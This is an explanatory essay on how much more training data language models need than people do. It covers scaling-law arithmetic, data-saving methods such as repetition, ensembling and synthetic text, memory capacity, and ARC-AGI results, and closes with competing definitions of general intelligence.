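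Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life helps, but he says no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He doesn't think the real obstacle is the expense of such an experiment or the possibility that the network would be too large for a car, though either might have deterred a company.

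Knoche agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially for training world models whose knowledge carries over to new tasks. But he gives about a 60% chance that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If those two years mean driving day and night, they total about 17,500 hours, still several hundred times as long as a teenager's lessons.

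## How far can known methods cut the data a language model needs?

The simplest proposal for language is also to use a much larger network. Larger networks tend to need less data, so one the size of a brain might learn from closer to the number of words a person encounters. Formulas called scaling laws put the possible reduction at roughly a factor of ten. The best combination of other methods has cut the data needed by slightly more than that, but only in experiments with very little text.

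### The scaling law

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, which researchers often call the Chinchilla law after a model the team built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training corpus, and A, B, E, a and b are constants that the team fitted to its results. The terms have these meanings:

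- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting new text. The error for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. After "a cup of", even a perfect model can't be certain of "tea".
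- A/N^a is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters. Hoffmann's team put a at 0.34, which means that doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of this error.
- B/D^b is the extra error from having limited data. With b at 0.28, doubling the data removes a little under a fifth of it.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems in how Hoffmann's team fitted the constants. Their corrected values are about 0.35 for a and 0.37 for b.

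### How much could size alone save?

Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no increase in size can close the gap between models and people. The calculation starts from a model that makes the best use of its training compute:

1. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% less data. At the best split, a small shift in either direction no longer reduces the loss. This happens when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
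2. The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term. With Hoffmann's constants, that is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82.
3. If the model becomes infinitely large, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^b, so the model needs less data by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). This comes to about 8.5 with Hoffmann's constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds it to 10.

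An infinitely large model could therefore do as well with about 5 trillion tokens as an ordinary model does with 40 trillion. Those 5 trillion tokens are still 18,000 to 21,000 times the 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood. An infinitely large model trained on 200 million words would do only about as well as an ordinary one trained on 2 billion tokens, which is not much more than GPT-1 was trained on in 2018.

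Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the basic result. This holds for constants near the measured ones, but the reduction in data grows rapidly as the exponents shrink. If a and b were both 0.06, an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of about 100,000. With exponents that small, however, doubling the parameters or the data would remove only 4% of the corresponding error, and the experiments show much larger improvements.

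### Does the brain's size explain its efficiency?

Patel was answering people who attribute human efficiency to brain size. Their explanation is broadly plausible. Evolution could add synapses, which require more food, but it couldn't give a child many more years to learn. It may therefore have produced an enormous network that learns from little data. AI companies had plenty of text and limited computing power, so they built smaller networks and trained them on more data.

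If each of the brain's 100 trillion or more synapses is equivalent to a parameter, the brain has at least 20 times as many parameters as Patel estimates for the leading models, and several hundred thousand for every word a person hears or reads. But according to the scaling law, enlarging a model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would only reduce the data it needs from 40 trillion tokens to between about 12 and 21 trillion, depending on which constants are right.

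A synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, so counting synapses may understate the brain's size. The count may instead overstate it if much of the neuron's detail does nothing useful. Neither possibility affects Patel's argument, which already allows the network to be infinitely large. If size explains human efficiency, the brain must use its size in a way that Hoffmann's models did not.

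### Weak points in the argument

The factor of 7 to 8.5 applies only to models with the best balance of size and data. Companies often train a small model on much more text than this balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the usual recommendation at 20 tokens per parameter and the practice for such models at 2,000. Most of a small model's avoidable error comes from its size, so it has more to gain from infinite size. Putting three examples into the formula gives these savings:

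| Model | Saving with Hoffmann's constants | Saving with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance of size and data | 8.5 times | 7 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 times | 170 times |
| 5 trillion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 2.6 times | 5 times |

The second row describes the smallest version of Llama 3.1. An infinitely large model would still need roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many words as a person to match this small model. The third row combines Patel's estimate of the leading models' size with one of the largest published corpora. Such models would gain less from added size than Patel allows.

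Another weakness is that Hoffmann's team fitted the law to models trained only once on plentiful text. Under the law, cutting the corpus from 400 million to 100 million tokens adds the same amount of error whatever the model's size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the cut added more error in larger models. A law in which size and data interact fitted their results much better. This correction helps Patel's case because it implies that extra size reduces error less when text is scarce.

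The law also applies only to comparisons between models. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even quite small language models at predicting the next token. No person matches a leading model's loss after 200 million words or any other number. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", but it isn't clear that they belong on a curve of this kind, since predicting web text isn't what makes a person intelligent.

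Most importantly, the law's constants describe one way of training, so a different method could have a smaller B or a larger b and need less data at any size. Several groups have looked for such methods, and many of them expect text to run short. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%.

### Reading the same text again

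The simplest way to save data is to reuse it. Training changes a model only slightly at each step, so one pass leaves a lot unlearned. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through a text are almost as good as the same amount of new text. Their experiments went up to 900 billion training tokens, so this is one of the few savings researchers have tested on a large scale.

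Further passes over the same text help less and eventually make the model worse, because it begins to memorise particular sentences. It might give "cocoa" a high probability after "a cup of" because one sentence in its corpus ended that way. Larger models memorise more easily. When Kim and colleagues trained models in the standard way on 200 million tokens, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they chose the best number of passes for each.

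To address this, they increased weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero, which discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, performance kept improving as models grew. The standard training method would have needed 2.1 times as much text to match the loss of their best single model. They estimate that an infinitely large model would raise this figure only to 2.3.

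Xu and colleagues added a second obstacle to memorising. Their models predict each token twice, once from the full text and once from a copy with some of the earlier tokens hidden at random. A model can't rely on one rare name to recognise a sentence if that name is often missing. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

### Averaging many models

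Kim and colleagues saved more data by ensembling, which means training several networks on the same text, each starting from different random numbers, and averaging their predictions. The networks make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out. In the simplest case, averaging M networks leaves 1/M of the random part of the error, so two networks achieve half of the possible gain and five achieve 80%. The averaged predictions of three networks with 300 million parameters each were better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

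An ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the standard recipe would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. Both savings are in addition to those from repetition, because the standard recipe already repeated the text as often as was useful. Kim and colleagues also tested corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest the saving would stay about the same with more text.

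A company could avoid the expense of running five networks for every answer by training a single network partly on text the five generate. Kim and colleagues trained one small network on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They report a much larger saving, 17.5 times, in a mathematics test. They took Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text out of a collection of 73 billion. The table shows its average score on three sets of mathematics problems:

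| Further training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated text | 35.8 |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight models | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble did slightly better than the model trained on the whole collection. However, that model used the original settings, and smaller batches might have improved it too. Llama had already trained on trillions of tokens, so the result is evidence about adding a skill to a model that is already trained. Patel thinks models are very inefficient at that too. The result gives little indication of how much text a model needs when it is trained from scratch.

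### A public contest on 100 million tokens

Q Labs, an AI company, runs a public contest called Slowrun, in which entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text with almost no limit on computing power. This text is about 75 million words, which is no more than a child might hear and less than most pretraining work uses. Models are scored by their loss on new text.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe the company's own method, which produces a large ensemble without training every member from the beginning:

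1. A network goes through the text in cycles of two passes. Each cycle begins with large changes to the parameters, which push the network towards a new solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. The program saves a copy at the end of each cycle.
2. Each new copy learns to match the previous copy's probabilities as well as the actual text. The text about the kettle contains only "tea", but the previous copy's prediction also shows that "coffee" would have been plausible and "gravel" would not.
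3. The program decides how much weight to give each copy by testing combinations of them on a small amount of separate text.

The table compares this method, called q0, with an ordinary ensemble of eight networks. All the networks had 1.8 billion parameters. The savings are relative to a standard training recipe. The last column is based on three multiple-choice tests, mostly of school science.

| Method | Total passes through the text | Loss | Saving in data, by loss | Saving in data, by test scores |
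|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate networks | 256 | 3.05 | 10 times | 12.2 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.00 | 12 times | 14.2 times |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.99 | 12.9 times | 16 times |

Most of the saving came from strong weight decay, repetition and ordinary ensembling. The figures based on test scores are less certain because the average score rose by less than two percentage points from the first row to the last, and each test has a margin of error of about one point.

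In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide computing power between larger networks, more networks and more passes over the data. Earlier recipes kept weight decay fixed. On 100 million tokens, such a recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, after about 10^19 operations, and more training raised the loss. Baron and colleagues increased weight decay along with the size of the network and the number of passes, and added networks when one was no longer enough. Their loss was 3.27 with the same computing power and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

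They also estimate that a second network becomes worthwhile above roughly 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens of text. For 100 million tokens, this is about 2 × 10^19 operations. For 40 trillion tokens, it would be 10^30, about 800 times the computation needed to train a model with 5 trillion parameters on that corpus once. Their largest corpus had only 400 million tokens, so the formula may not hold that far. If it does, companies with huge corpora currently have better uses for their computing power than ensembles.

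### Synthetic text and artificial practice

Another approach is to have a model write extra training text based on the real corpus. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It has three steps:

1. A program finds pairs of documents in the corpus on similar subjects, such as a recipe for bread and an article about yeast.
2. A model learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
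3. The model does this for documents throughout the corpus, and its output joins the real text in the training of a new model.

Normal pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little direct use of the connections between documents. The second step trains the model to learn what two documents have in common. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training, the method worked better than repeating the same text. On question-answering tests, it gave up to 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much real text.

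If each doubling of the data raises the score by about the same amount, 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much text is equivalent to having roughly six times as much text, not 12. This is my own rough conversion, but it suggests that the method substantially reduces the data needed, and the test used far more text than the ensemble experiments did. Some of the gain came from outside the corpus, because a program that other people had already trained found the similar documents.

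Artificial practice doesn't have to involve language. Much as McCoy and Griffiths prepared a network with artificial languages, Dan Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on cellular automata. These are grids of cells that all change at once according to one rule. For example, a rule might turn a cell black whenever two of its neighbours are black. The rule is different each time, so the model has to infer it from the earlier grids to predict the next one. Lee's team hoped this would strengthen the kind of in-context learning that is also useful for language.

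Models that began with 160 million tokens of this practice had up to 6% lower perplexity after training on ordinary text. Perplexity is e^L, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. This warm-up worked better than a warm-up on ten times as many tokens of web text.

Most of this advantage disappeared in a retest in October 2026. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the result, with an improvement of 5.4%. They then used a narrower range for the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This improved both kinds of model, but those without the warm-up improved more, and the difference disappeared.

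They also tested the warm-up with other amounts of text. With 50 or 100 million tokens, it still helped if the computing it used wasn't counted, but with a billion tokens it no longer helped. When both methods used the same amount of computing, repeating 100 million tokens of real text gave a lower loss than any artificial warm-up they tried. The models also forgot how to predict the automata once they began to train on text. Mixing automata and text throughout training prevented this but didn't noticeably improve the models' language. The small benefit at about the amount of language a child hears is relevant to the comparison with people, who may bring some similar preparation to language, but it is far too small to explain much of the gap between people and models.

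### Using the same layer repeatedly

An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A recursive transformer passes the token through the same layer many times, so it can do more computation without gaining parameters that it could use to memorise the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* tested this on 10 million and 100 million words. It also shrank the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters.

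The gains were small. After 100 million words, a network that used its layer 24 times averaged 63.9 on three language tests, while the best ordinary network averaged 63.5 with three times as many parameters. After 10 million words, the averages were 45.8 and 45.1. Training on ten times as much text raised the averages by about 18 points, so the advantage of repeating the layer was equivalent to only 6 to 10% more text. The smaller network did best when it used its layer 16 times, and became slightly worse beyond that.

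### How much of the gap remains?

Multiplying all these savings together would overstate the total, because several of the methods solve the same problem. Some earlier studies had found that diffusion models, which learn by restoring hidden words, need less data than models that predict the next word. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay (a safeguard against memorising), where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the next-word model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so the diffusion model's advantage had come mainly from the next-word model's lack of protection against memorising. Hiding tokens still helped when the team added it to a strongly regularised model, but only by a factor of 1.3.

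The 12.9-fold reduction in data that Q Labs measured is therefore a better guide, since it is the total for several methods used together. It probably includes much of the benefit of a larger network, because the network had 18 parameters for every token of text, while the usual recommendation is one for every 20 tokens. It is also more than the 7- to 8.5-fold reduction that the scaling law allows for an infinitely large network. The two figures come from different training recipes and text, but the comparison supports the point that the law doesn't limit what better methods can do.

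If the same saving applied to 40 trillion tokens, a model would need about 3 trillion, or nearly 12,000 times as many words as a person. But the savings may not carry over, because the contest used a corpus only one 400,000th that size. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that their saving would carry over, while the benefit of the automata had disappeared by a billion tokens. Even if the savings from repetition (a factor of 4), ensembling (3.75), hidden tokens (1.3) and synthetic text (6) all multiplied, they would cut the data needed by a factor of about 120, and a model would still need more than a thousand times as many words as a person.

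Some companies hope to find much larger savings. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes thinks people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models, and may replace the standard way of adjusting parameters. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need a hundredth of the data. Neither company's goal is a measured result. Flapping Airplanes has since raised another $1 billion, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. The only technology that article describes is software that keeps graphics chips busier, which would save computing time rather than data.

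## What do today's models gain from trillions of tokens?

Whether it matters that models need so much text depends partly on what they learn from it. They can learn facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, and skills, such as writing a short program. They can also become able to learn new things quickly from a prompt. A model learns most grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and begins to learn from its prompt after a few billion tokens. Its knowledge of facts seems to keep improving well into the trillions.

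### How much text does each ability need?

In 2021, Yian Zhang and colleagues at New York University compared five versions of one type of network, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. To find out what each version had learned, they trained simple classifiers to predict information such as a word's part of speech from the network's internal numbers. If a very simple classifier succeeds, the network has probably already computed that information.

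The networks had learned most of the grammatical information after 10 to 100 million words. Common sense took much more text. Between 1 billion and 30 billion words, the networks were still getting better at sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader uses common sense to tell that "it" means the trophy.

Later experiments showed that these amounts depend heavily on which text a model is trained on. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li at Microsoft trained very small networks on about two million short stories (a little under half a billion tokens) that used only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. The networks wrote fluent stories that mostly made sense, something much larger models trained on ordinary web text often failed to do. In the same year, another Microsoft team trained a model called phi-1 on 7 billion tokens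 of selected code and textbook-like lessons. It solved 51% of a set of short Python exercises, compared with 34% for StarCoder, a model twelve times larger trained on a trillion tokens. But larger language models had generated the training stories and many of the lessons, so the small models benefited indirectly from a much bigger corpus.

Models continue to gain exam knowledge far beyond these amounts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy, on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 35% after a trillion tokens. Llama 2, at the same size, scored 45% after 2 trillion, and the slightly larger Llama 3 scored 67% after 15 trillion. Meta also chose its text more carefully each time, so the gains did not come from volume alone.

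### How much do people and models remember?

Models need so much text to learn facts partly because they seldom learn one from a single mention. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that contained both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. A person interested in a subject may need to hear a fact only once or twice.

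Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge a language model can store. They trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random data, which can only be memorised, and estimated the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

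The best-known estimate of how much people remember comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. He compared how well people could fill in words missing from a passage when they had or hadn't read it before, and used the difference to estimate how much they had remembered. He made similar estimates for pictures and other material, and concluded that people store a bit or two per second, which adds up to about a billion bits over a lifetime after allowing for forgetting.

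In 2019, Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that knowing a language takes up roughly 12.5 million bits of a person's memory, or about 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of this stores the meanings of words, and only about 700 bits store grammar. The small figure for grammar fits the finding that models learn grammar from relatively little text, although it assumes that the learner already knows which kinds of rules are possible.

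| What is stored | Bits |
|---|---|
| A person's knowledge of one language | 12.5 million |
| Everything a person remembers, according to Landauer | 1 billion |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bits each | 16 billion |
| Model with 5 trillion parameters, at 2 bits each | 10 trillion |

The largest models could therefore hold about 10,000 times as much as a person remembers. If a person accumulates a billion bits evenly over 70 years, she has about 260 million by age 18, or 1.3 bits for each of the 200 million words she has heard or read. A model that stores 10 trillion bits from 40 trillion tokens keeps about 0.33 bits per word. By this measure, a person is only about four times as efficient as the model.

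That comparison is very rough. Much of what a person remembers comes from her senses, and Landauer's tests wouldn't detect skills such as riding a bicycle. The model's figure is a limit measured under ideal conditions, and real corpora mention most facts far fewer than 1,000 times. Still, the comparison suggests that models use much of the extra text to learn more than any person knows.

A small corpus meant to produce general intelligence could leave out most of those facts. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has suggested building a "cognitive core", a small model that is good at reasoning but stores few facts and looks up what it needs, as people do. But a model needs quite a lot of stored knowledge to interpret what it looks up, and nobody has yet trained such a core on a human-sized corpus.

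### Is a trained model already a quick learner?

In-context learning seems to depend partly on a simple mechanism in parts of the network called induction heads. If a document mentions "Anna Zelenka" and then "Anna" again several pages later, these heads find the earlier "Anna" and make the word that followed it, "Zelenka", more probable. In larger models, similar parts can match things that are alike but not identical, which helps the model continue a pattern in new examples.

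In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form quite suddenly, after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and that in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. Charpentier and colleagues cite this result to explain why BabyLM models learn so little from their prompts. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues found that such mechanisms appeared after similar numbers of tokens in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

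Even 2.5 billion tokens is about nine times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. However, these experiments hardly repeated any text, so they don't show whether a model could develop the same ability by training many times on a smaller corpus. The kind of data matters as well. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind found that networks trained on images of handwritten characters became able to learn from examples when there were many rare characters and each tended to appear several times in quick succession. Everyday life has the same pattern, since a child may hear nothing about giraffes for months and then a great deal about them in one afternoon.

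Once a model has this ability, it can use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. One could reasonably conclude that a trained model is an efficient learner, and that training on trillions of tokens is like an education, which it needs only once.

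Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in the Kalamang result came from the translated sentences, and almost none from the book's explanations of grammar. This makes the result less impressive, since a human student would expect to learn something from the explanations.

### Why does a new professional skill need hundreds of experts?

Patel replies that AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to help teach a model each new skill. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cites job advertisements from firms that supply training data. The firms want people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic financial filings or produce market research in the style of a management consultant. Patel compares the resulting model to a person who needs decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn to tidy up a Word file.

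The model also works much harder on each exercise. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model try it hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The model produces a large group of answers to the same task.
2. A program or another model marks them.
3. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

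If every answer fails, training has no successful answers to strengthen. A model with a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.1%. According to Patel, this is why companies need so many human examples, which raise the chance of success enough for practice to start working.

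Patel also argues that data must be the main source of progress because open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect a model's answers and train on them, but can't copy the details of how its developer trained it. The argument is plausible, though ideas also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs.

The comparison with a student is a little unfair, because companies want a professional standard of work. Law and accountancy graduates still need supervision after years of study. But this higher standard doesn't explain the Word files. A model doesn't retain what it learns from a prompt, so the expensive training is partly a way to make a skill permanent and reliable.

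### What do the ARC puzzles measure?

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that this kind of efficiency is what intelligence means. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone says little, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough training data. Leaving out some details, his definition is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (priors + experience)

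Difficulty here means how different the test is from anything the learner has practised. If two systems start with the same priors and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, meant to hold most of them constant.

Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the grid on the left into the one on the right. The rule might be to remove everything except the largest shape, or to let each shape fall until it hits something. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to one more grid, getting every square correct. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to count and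 that objects hold together.

People with no special training have solved every puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, at about $0.20 per puzzle, after training on a huge number of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

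Small networks never trained on general text can also solve many of the puzzles. The table combines results from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and other reports. The results come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
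| CompressARC | under 0.1 million | 20–34 | 4 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | – | 2 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | – | 8 |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | 76 | 17 |
| Small network in the 2026 contest | 76 million | – | 36 |

CompressARC uses the least data. As ARC Prize explains, it trains on a single puzzle, with no pretraining or outside data. It looks for the shortest description of all the puzzle's grids, on the principle that the simplest rule is probably the right one.

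Cognizant's network took just over four hours on one graphics processor to train from scratch and answer the whole ARC-AGI-1 set. It scored 76%, compared with the 64% that Solim LeGris and colleagues measured for ordinary people on the same set in 2024. So trillions of tokens aren't necessary for this kind of reasoning. But the people had never seen such puzzles, while the network had trained on nothing else. Its training included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. Cognizant's researchers also rotated and recoloured the grids to create more practice, which taught the network that direction and colour usually don't matter. The network scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2, and it can only solve puzzles.

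### Do the puzzles favour people?

A person sees a grid as a picture and can spot a blue square inside a red frame at a glance. A language model usually receives the grid as a string of numbers, in which two vertically adjacent cells may be thirty numbers apart. Chollet's rule that puzzles should need only common knowledge doesn't remove people's advantage, because they have had years of practice at seeing shapes. Critics therefore argue that the test partly measures how well a system's visual priors match ours.

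Two results support them. In 2025, Keya Hu and colleagues at MIT treated the puzzles as images and used a network designed for vision. With only 18 million parameters and no training outside ARC, it scored 54% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several networks reached 60%, close to the average person's score. Cognizant's network read the squares one at a time, but its designers labeled each square with its row and column to preserve the layout.

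Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a video game. A similar test could measure the advantage by giving people the ARC grids as lists of numbers, with the rows in a scrambled order. Most people would probably do much worse. The objection weakens the case that people have a better learning method, but, as with the video game, it does not explain the learned part of their priors.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

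ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people, so it measures how much experience the player needs to learn each game.

In the spring, the leading models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to an analysis of 160 games described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

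| Model | Score with ARC Prize's standard software (%) | Score with the company's own software (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | below 1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The difference between the columns comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. A harness like OpenAI's wouldn't help a model that couldn't work out the rules, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing the high score to this software. A person playing the game also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, but ARC Prize thinks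 a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness too.

For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. In one run with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact code it invented and used them to plan several moves ahead. Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

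Running the full set cost about $19,000 with OpenAI's harness and $26,000 with the standard one. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted. One cheaper system, an agent called baseline1, gets a language model to write a Python program that simulates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and then plans with it. According to its developer, it scored 99% on the public games for about $400.

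Astra's result is the best evidence so far that a model trained on an enormous corpus can learn something new from as little experience as a person needs. It came after Patel's argument about hundreds of experts and weakens the general claim behind it, but it doesn't refute the claim about professional skills. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and a player can master one in a few hundred moves, all of which fit into the prompt. Learning to be a good lawyer takes years, and much of the feedback is late or unclear.

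The count of actions also leaves out everything that happened before the game. Chollet's formula puts both priors and experience in the denominator, so Astra would look far less intelligent if its trillions of tokens counted, though a person's childhood and evolutionary inheritance would have to count too. A company could also train a model on thousands of artificial games of the same kind, as contestants did with the puzzles, and the score would not account for this practice.

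### Can a slow learner be generally intelligent?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. This definition excludes systems that learn less efficiently than people, even if they can learn the same skills.

Others care only about the range of things a system can do. In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed this measure:

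intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^−K × V

V is the total reward the system would earn in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that could simulate it, so simple environments count for more. A slow learner loses some reward while it learns. But if a system starts with the right knowledge, its score doesn't depend on how it got that knowledge. The ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues also mostly measures what a system can do, apart from its section on long-term memory.

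The two views differ only when there is something new to learn. A surgeon who trained for 40 years is as useful as one who trained for ten if both can now do the same operations. But if the hospital then buys a new instrument, one of them may need four times as long to learn it. By the working definition used here, the slower surgeon still qualifies, but one who couldn't learn the instrument at all would not.

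Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that slow learning may not matter commercially. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would be close to retirement before starting work. A model can do it in months, and every copy then has the skill. If it costs $50 million to teach a model something that costs $50,000 to teach a person, the model is a thousand times more expensive to train, but the training pays for itself once its copies have replaced the training of a thousand people. This works for common skills that stay the same for years, but not for the habits of one small firm or for a job that brings unfamiliar problems every day.

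A model that learns inefficiently also needs a way to test many attempts. In mathematics, it can make up for inefficiency with more tries, because a program such as Lean can check huge numbers of attempted proofs with little computation. Reorganising a school gives only one result, after a year or two, so a model that needed a thousand attempts to learn how to do it would need a thousand schools.

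The mathematical results of 2026 show how far a system can go when answers are easy to check. AI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with Levent Alpöge. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Any definition of general intelligence that depends only on solving hard intellectual problems would have to include such systems.

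They don't show that the same systems can do everything else. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview with the maker of a popular series of mathematics videos, Patel recalled asking three years earlier whether a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to AGI. Sanderson had predicted that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. In November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

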